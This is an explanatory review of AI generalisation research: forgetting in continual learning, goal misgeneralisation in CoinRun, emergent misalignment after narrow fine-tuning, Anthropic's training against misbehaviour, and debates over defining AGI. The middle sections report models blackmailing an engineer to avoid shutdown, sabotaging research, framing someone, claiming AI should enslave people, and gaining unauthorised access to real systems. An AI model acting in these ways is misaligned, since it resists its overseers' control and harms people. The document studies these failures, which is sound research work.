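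The model's recall of a fact depended mostly on how it learned later facts. In a further experiment, it learned one fact and then ten others. When the later ten came as repeated statements, it answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly, however it had learned that fact, compared with 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples.

The model trained on repeated statements still held some information about some facts it seemed to have forgotten, but could not use it to answer questions. When it failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a statement of that fact.

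Outside notes can cause forgetting too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on task k after training on the first i of K tasks, then

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over all tasks before the last.

A negative value means forgetting. For example, a task whose score falls from 80% just after training to 50% at the end contributes −30 points. One method, which rewrote the model's instructions but not its weights, improved accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

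The best method in this experiment used the model's previous version as a teacher, which kept each update from changing the model too much. It was the only one to finish all three tasks at or above the starting level. But when the researchers used it to teach the model facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts better, but did badly at predicting share prices, where the feedback was very noisy. None of the eight methods did well in every setting.

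A model can forget some answers while its overall score stays the same. If it starts getting 10% of the questions right that it used to get wrong, and another 10% wrong that it used to get right, its accuracy does not change, but anyone who relied on the lost answers will notice. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) therefore reports the number of gained and lost answers separately.

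### Could notes replace learning in the weights?

If notes and long context windows work well enough, nobody needs to change a model's weights, so the forgetting that such changes can cause hardly matters. The evidence that they work well enough is fairly strong for short tasks. With its weights fixed, Opus 5 improved more than the average student in Li and colleagues' games. When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, their small model answered 91% of questions acceptably, although they graded these answers more leniently than the answers behind the 46% figure. People can also read and correct notes much more easily than weights.

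The usual reply is that not all skill and judgement can be written down. A good Othello player may see at once that a move is bad without being able to list the reasons, and a list would not give a beginner the same ability. Guo and colleagues' agents, which recorded sound principles and then ignored them, seem to fit this view. So does an agent in one of Li and colleagues' games that knew which rooms were unsafe for which hotel guests, but filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. On its next attempt, however, it reserved rooms in advance without any change to its weights.

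Notes can also include programs, so they can hold skills that nobody could put into ordinary advice. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), AI agents wrote and improved programs that played 12 competitive games. The programs took first place in human rankings in six of the games, but only one of those was among the six games with the most complex rules.

The limited length of the context window is a more serious problem. If a job produces 50,000 tokens of records a day, a window of a million tokens is full after 20 working days. From then on, the system has to summarise its records or search them, and both require judgement about what will matter later. An experienced employee doesn't have to look up most of what the job has taught them.

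Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that an agent can never stop learning because the world is so much more complex than the agent. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two founded, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiments with small language models do not yet support his confidence, but they did not test his method.

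On tasks that last minutes or hours, strong models can learn a lot without changing their weights. Failures to apply notes occurred mostly in particular agent designs and weaker models, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether notes would still work after months.

### A test lasting months

A decisive test would put AI systems and new employees in the same job for six months. One system would keep notes, another would also update its weights, and a third would start each day with an empty memory. The developers would have to keep the underlying model the same throughout, since otherwise a new release could look like learning. At the end, all of them would do the same unseen tasks, and the gain from experience would be

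score with six months of memory − score of the same model with none.

Before-and-after scores can rise because the work has become easier, and comparing the systems at the end avoids this problem. The tasks should include some that last came up in the first month, to measure forgetting. They should also include some whose procedures have changed, to test whether the system can revise what it has learned. The new employees' improvement would show how much there was to learn.

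The same experiment could measure how much of the job can be written down. Experienced employees would write the best guide they could, and the researchers would give it to new recruits and to a model with no experience of the job. If the recruits did much worse than the experienced employees, the guide must have left out something learned through practice. If the model did as well as the experienced employees, it would not need that practice. If the model did worse and only the system with updated weights matched the employees, that would be strong evidence that notes are not enough.

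## Whether an AI's goals carry over to new contexts along with its skills

In ARC-AGI-3, a player knows it has found the right goal when the level ends. Most real tasks give no such signal, so a system that plans well in an unfamiliar setting may pursue the wrong goal without finding out.

More skill makes this problem bigger. Suppose a system copes with half of the unfamiliar situations it meets, has the right aim in 90% of all unfamiliar situations, and the two are independent. It does the right thing 45% of the time, skilfully does the wrong thing 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If it learns to cope with every situation but its aims don't improve, it does the right thing 90% of the time and skilfully does the wrong thing 10% of the time.

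### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

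Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

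Training could not tell the two goals apart. Let R be 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 otherwise, and let R′ be 1 if it reaches the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. In every training level the two events coincide, so for any way of playing, π,

E[R | π] = E[R′ | π].

Reinforcement learning changes the network only in response to reward, and the rewards would have been identical whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or to move right. More levels of the same kind would therefore not have helped. The outcome depended on which goal was easier to learn, and moving right was easier because it doesn't require recognising a coin. Image classifiers that learn shortcuts have the same problem, but the agent also takes actions based on what it learned.

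The CoinRun agent failed even though its designers had written the reward correctly. It scored badly on the same reward they had used to train it, whereas an agent with a badly written reward can score well while doing something its designers did not want.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that always heads right picks up about 59% of randomly placed coins, it misses 41% of the reward in those levels, or about 0.8% of the total. In the other levels, heading right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so any difference favoured the coin. The cow detector needed a larger share of new pictures because background had been the better cue on the farms.

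The amount of variety an agent needs in training differs between tasks. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in a maze, varying the cheese's position within a region at the top right. The agent still tended to head for the corner unless the region was quite large.

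Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, presented a proprietary method as a solution. Their agent observed the new levels without reward and produced two hypotheses about what it had been rewarded for. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more practice in the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but Armstrong and colleagues called the problem solved too early, since the agent still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time.

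People can also easily read too definite a goal into such behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But its value function was highest just before the wall and was almost unaffected by the coin. The part of the network that chose actions had learned to favour moving right, while the part that estimated value had learned to favour being at the wall.

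### Narrow training with wide effects

Language models usually receive their goals in words, so the equivalent question is whether their standards of conduct carry over to new contexts. Developers shape these standards partly by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. One might expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to affect little else.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the code was just as flawed but the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

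Not every harmful answer from a fine-tuned model is evidence of the effect. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more of it has not generalised beyond that subject, and a model that has become worse at everything may give harmful answers by mistake. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that tests each model outside its training subject, checks its general ability and compares it with a model fine-tuned on harmless data. The benchmark covers eight open models and 13 datasets. It also distinguishes kinds of misbehaviour, because two models can give the same share of bad answers but misbehave in entirely different ways.

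Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but found no strong examples.

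Removing the bad examples may not be enough to prevent such effects. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a model picks up from answers written by a "teacher" model. These included confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining data transmit the traits.

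### Teaching Claude to behave well

The blackmail test was developed by Anthropic, which also develops the Claude models. It puts a model in a fictional dilemma in which, for example, it can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test asked the model to act on its own using software tools. They think the model treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

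Researchers tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the unethical action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
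| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most striking because the training looked much less like the test. In training, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. That model also did better than the others on a separate, broader assessment of conduct. Narrower training can carry over less well. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas.

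Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

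OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar method. Training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected the model's behaviour on subjects close to those of the documents, but these effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Models trained on the two kinds of document also scored similarly in realistic chats and agent tasks. The results may differ because the later reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment was also aimed at making the model harmless, so it would have reinforced what the documents taught.

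Other improvements in conduct have carried over more widely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. OpenAI reported broad benefits from reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough to improve newer models.

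Anthropic still regards the problem as unsolved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows only that some training carries over to some tests. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

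How far the effects of training spread evidently depends on more than how narrow its subject is. Insecure code is a narrow subject, but secretly giving it to someone who trusts you suggests a bad character. Refusing to blackmail an engineer fits a good character, but it also fits the rule "refuse in scenes like this one". As in CoinRun, the model could have learned any of several things from the examples, and developers cannot easily tell which.

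### Obedience to an experimenter

People's conduct also changes with the situation. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the other person was an actor. About 65% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts when the actor was in another room. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth obeyed to the end.

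In a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger repeated a shortened version of Milgram's experiment, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's study. Some of Milgram's participants said they had doubted that the shocks were real. Similar doubt would make the Claude tests harder to interpret too, if the model takes the scene for fiction.

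Milgram's participants had presumably all learned that it is wrong to hurt an innocent person, and most could have explained why, but this did not ensure that they acted on it. The results count against the idea that good conduct carries over reliably to new situations in people but not in machines. They don't show that the two are equally unreliable, because nobody has tested people and models in the same range of situations.

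### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Plausibly, this is because ten thousand refusals fit both "don't coerce people" and "refuse in scenes like this one", while explaining that coercion is wrong favours the first. Telling someone in Tenenbaum's number game that the rule has to do with powers of two would similarly help them choose among the rules that fit the examples.

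The fall from 15% to 3% supports this, but the two sets of answers differed in more than their reasons. To produce the better answers, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, which they removed before training. In the best set, they told Claude to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. These instructions could have changed the tone and caution of the answers as well as adding explanations. Similarly, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, but rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

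Alternatively, the model may have learned a habit of discussing ethics before acting, which helps it at the time. That would still be useful, but it would be a form of test-time adaptation, and the benefit might vanish when the model has to act without writing anything first.

A better experiment would keep the situations and final actions the same and change only the explanations. One model would get no explanation, the second would get a moral one, the third would get an irrelevant passage of the same length, and the fourth would get a selfish reason, such as that blackmail would damage the company's reputation. If moral reasons matter, the second model should do best in new situations. The fourth should do worse where blackmail would help the company's reputation, just as the CoinRun agent failed once the coin was no longer at the end. Researchers could then repeat the tests without letting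 the models write out their reasoning, on models from several developers, and after further reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

The tests would also have to be large, because a low rate of misbehaviour is hard to establish. If a model behaves well in all n independent trials, the highest rate p that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

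A perfect record in 1,000 trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million cases. Even that limit applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the trials.

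## What generalisation means for claims of artificial general intelligence

Most people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Sutskever told Patel that the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could beat the world champion but do nothing else. A general system has to generalise, but researchers disagree about how far, and about whether it matters how quickly the system learns. They therefore disagree about whether existing systems are AGI.

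### Four definitions

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards and that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

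A chess program collects reward only in chess and a few similar games, so its total stays small however well it plays. To get a high total, an agent must be able to learn what brings reward in an unknown environment. Slow learning lowers the total, because V includes the time spent learning. But the agent doesn't have to choose its own goals, since every environment supplies the reward.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no general method can find the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment's description is 10 bits longer in another language, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. The sum also includes vast numbers of environments that no person would care about, so it measures something closer to what Hassabis called universal intelligence than to human intelligence.

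Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. With some details left out, his measure is the average over a set of tasks of

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of what a task demands that the practice material does not teach. Suppose a person and a model reach the same skill at tasks of equal generalisation difficulty. The person starts with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needs 2 units of practice, while the model starts with 6 and needs 14. The model scores a fifth as much as the person because the score is divided by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 20 for the model and 4 for the person. ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI on the same idea, requiring that a system can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

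*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It takes ten abilities from a well-established psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and storing long-term memories. Each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total, because a system with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% even if it remembered nothing from one working day to the next.

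OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the definition as "all" such work, which is much harder to satisfy. Under the charter's wording, a system could outperform people at most work while failing at every unusual job. The definition also doesn't depend on how the system acquired its skills, so a system that generalises weakly could meet it through very broad training, at least until the work changed.

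### The argument that AGI already exists

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

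Erika Johnson, who described Chen and colleagues' commentary for the University of California, explains that a generally intelligent system may make mistakes, lack some skills and work quite differently from a brain. No individual person knows everything either. Chen and colleagues think that machines should face the same standard as people, who credit each other with general intelligence based on conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head to check for understanding.

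Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence for artificial general intelligence in three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The second tier is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

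They accept that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires such independence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, quotes their comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They say such a system would be intelligent even though it never started anything.

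Will Conner, a reader who commented on the site, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and objected that the Oracle comparison is a weak argument against this. The comparison does show that a system can wait for requests and still be intelligent. But many requests leave the goal partly open. An office manager whose boss says "sort out these complaints" has to decide whether to calm the customers or fix the product. Working out the goal is a cognitive task that people do, so by the commentary's definition an AGI system must be able to do it too. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a limited form of this ability.

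Chen and colleagues also set aside the argument about sample efficiency, saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but the faster learner will probably also be better at the next game, which makes them more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Models may already have enough skills to count as intelligent if intelligence means having skills, but a list of those skills cannot show whether they acquire new ones efficiently, as Chollet's definition requires.

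The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection to using typed tests to judge intelligence. A huge table that listed a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that the same behaviour can be better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a computer.

This is a serious problem for conversation tests, but less so for tests of generalisation, because whoever fills in the table can only include answers they know. A system that solves a hidden game or an open mathematical problem cannot have looked up the solution. It may still work very differently from a person, but it must be doing more than retrieving stored replies.

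### The reply and what has changed since

*Nature* also published a short response, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing high scores with general intelligence and of weakening what AGI has always meant. They say, citing Legg and Hutter, that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones.

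Very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In an experiment published in 1964, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. This didn't show that pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models and people often gave the same ratings of how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

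As with the cow detector, matching answers in familiar cases are weak evidence of what a system will do in unfamiliar ones, so the claims Quattrociocchi and colleagues make about how models perform in unfamiliar cases matter a great deal. Later results in 2026 have made several of these claims outdated.

One argument against claims of artificial general intelligence is that models struggle with long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months,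 or increase roughly tenfold each year.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI proofs of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, saying that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them and that the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. The first point no longer applies to AI mathematics as a whole. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. A proof-checking program has verified the main result.

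The point about known techniques is harder to assess, partly because human mathematicians recombine techniques too. A better reason for caution is that mathematics is only one subject, and its answers are unusually easy to check. In October, OpenAI posted a model's results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted, or about 9%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that most of the problems came with only one prompt. Because nobody knew the answers beforehand, the results are strong evidence that the model can go beyond what it has read, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in legal or hospital work.

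A third claim was that models depend on people to formulate their tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results in games with no stated goal are evidence against this, although people still chose the games and told the model to win.

The economic claims have lasted better. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited evidence that only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, put the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit at 37%, no higher than before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which nobody can check yet. Low returns may reflect slow adoption by firms as well as poor generalisation by models, so they do not show which is holding AI back.

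The claim that models are brittle is still partly true, since even the best ones were inconsistent on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Forlini reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive all at once but now thought it had come in pieces. He said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model.

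Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report from The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Nobody could prove him wrong under so loose a definition. OpenAI's charter offers a firmer standard, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically useful work. In that test, professionals compare a model's output with a person's on tasks from 44 occupations. TNW adds that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

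ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced Astra's most striking result, called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the games would not prove a system was AGI.

Astra's improvement varied across other measures. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two broad indexes. The research group Epoch AI, whose index combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra clearly first. Artificial Analysis, which tests knowledge, coding and reading, gave it 61 points, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra had crossed some threshold of general ability, it should have improved nearly everywhere. The mixed results suggest a large advance in particular abilities, such as working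 out unfamiliar games.

Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet nevertheless described progress as twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, he had guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, but Astra took six months. His caveat about targeting is a reason not to read too much into that speed, because a developer who concentrates on one test can improve on it faster than on anything else. Models' rapid progress on long software tasks and open mathematical problems is more persuasive evidence for an earlier forecast.

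Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) on the day the model was released. He called Astra impressive but stressed that his judgement was very tentative. He had campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic world models, and felt vindicated that Astra's notes described the games in symbols and rules. He wanted to know how robust this ability was. He expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

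Marcus challenged Brockman's claim by citing ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by the forum user gleem, reproduces the list. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

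Some of these now look close. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on learning new video games, but its games are simple and wait for the player to move, unlike most commercial games. About 45% of the papers that OpenAI posted in October came with proofs a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But those papers contained the model's own results, and the bet covers any kind of proof by anyone.

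The list works better as a set of varied challenges than as a definition of AGI. gleem objects that nobody uses such tasks to measure human intelligence, and almost every human would fail the hardest ones. An AI that failed to win a Nobel Prize could still be as general as a person. It would count more against Brockman's claim if a model could not reliably explain the plot of a film.

### Comparing the definitions with the evidence

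Paid work is where the evidence is hardest to interpret. METR's time horizons show how long a task models can complete, mostly in software, and say little about how many kinds of job they could do. They also use a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. With a horizon of 27 hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours would be

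2^(−t/27).

It would then succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 4 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than 25 minutes. Real models do not fail at such a steady rate, but the example shows that a model that can do a task may still be far from reliable enough to do it unsupervised.

Finishing more tasks does not always lead to a matching increase in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and get it to customers. Those steps may be slow because AI is bad at them or because firms have not yet reorganised around it, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

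| Definition | Most relevant evidence in late 2026 | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Human-level play in short, unfamiliar games | Nobody can calculate the score |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Fewer moves than people in new games, but no comparison over months | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Very strong mathematics, with weaker visual perception and lasting memory | Probably not |
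| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Software tasks of up to 27 hours, completed half the time | Not shown |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks | Expert results in many fields, but uneven reliability on easy questions | Plausibly, depending on "almost all" |

Models come closest to meeting the definition with the fewest requirements about learning. Chen and colleagues have a stronger case now than in February, because models have since made discoveries that belong in their highest tier. The ARC Prize definition includes everything people can learn, but ARC-AGI-3 tested only skills that take minutes to learn. Its measure of efficiency also counts a model's moves in a game but leaves out pretraining. Under Chollet's formula, knowledge from pretraining would count against a model, just as upbringing and evolutionary inheritance would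 count against a person, but nobody has found a good way to measure the two on the same scale.

### A mind that can learn any job

Sutskever thinks the usual picture of AGI is mistaken. More pretraining made models better at nearly everything, he told Patel, so people came to imagine AGI as a finished system that could do every task. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for it by continually learning.

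Sutskever would rather build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Its education would begin after release. Patel described this as the difference between a mind that can do every job and one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

A fair reading of "any job" is any job that some person could learn, because few individuals could become both a surgeon and a concert pianist. One AI system would then have to do a range of jobs that people can do only collectively, which is more than anyone expects of one person.

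If generality means being able to learn, a test of what a system already knows is only indirect evidence of it. A model trained to do 95% of jobs might be unable to learn the rest, while a system that knows little at first but learns quickly could master them all. A developer also could not prove at release that a system was AGI. The proof would come months later, from how well the system had done in jobs nobody had prepared it for. Safety testing would have the same difficulty, because the system would go on learning after the tests, and the public would be using it in its later state.

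Slow learning could matter less for a model that can be copied. Suppose a model needs 100 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies can then do that job. The model has used only 1% as much experience per worker. This advantage depends on the jobs being similar. If customers and procedures differed at every workplace, each copy would have much to learn for itself, and slow learning would again be a disadvantage.

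Patel suggested that copies could also combine what they had learned in different jobs, which people cannot do. One model might then be able to do every job in the economy, even if no one had improved its basic design. Sutskever thought that this could lead to very rapid economic growth, but that the growth was hard to predict because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. The argument depends on combining the lessons without losing any, but present methods of updating a model's weights often damage what it already knows.

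### ARC-AGI-4 and moving goalposts

Now that ARC-AGI-3 is nearly exhausted as a test, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and open-ended innovation. Case and Danger associate ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation. The "invention gap" is the difference between being able to solve a problem someone has set and being able to come up with something new and worthwhile that nobody specified.

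A guest who works out how to use an unlabelled coffee machine is doing the sort of thing that ARC-AGI-3 tests. A guest who notices that the machine wastes hot water, decides this is worth fixing and builds a device to reuse the water has invented something. The first guest knows the task is over when coffee comes out, but the second had to find a problem and has to judge whether the device is any good.

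Invention is difficult to score because a test has to reward answers that are both new and useful, which excludes copies of good designs and most random output. The test also needs a way to recognise good answers that its designers did not think of.

The mathematical results of 2026 cover only part of the invention gap. A proof may require inventing new concepts, which is a real achievement. But Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis himself, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was important. An AI that closed the gap would also pose questions that people came to find worth answering.

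The foundation says it replaces each benchmark as soon as models master it because it is measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so its tests have to change as AI improves. This can look like moving the goalposts, but it is reasonable as long as the definition of AGI stays the same, and Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiently has not changed since 2019. In December 2024, he also proposed a stopping point, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

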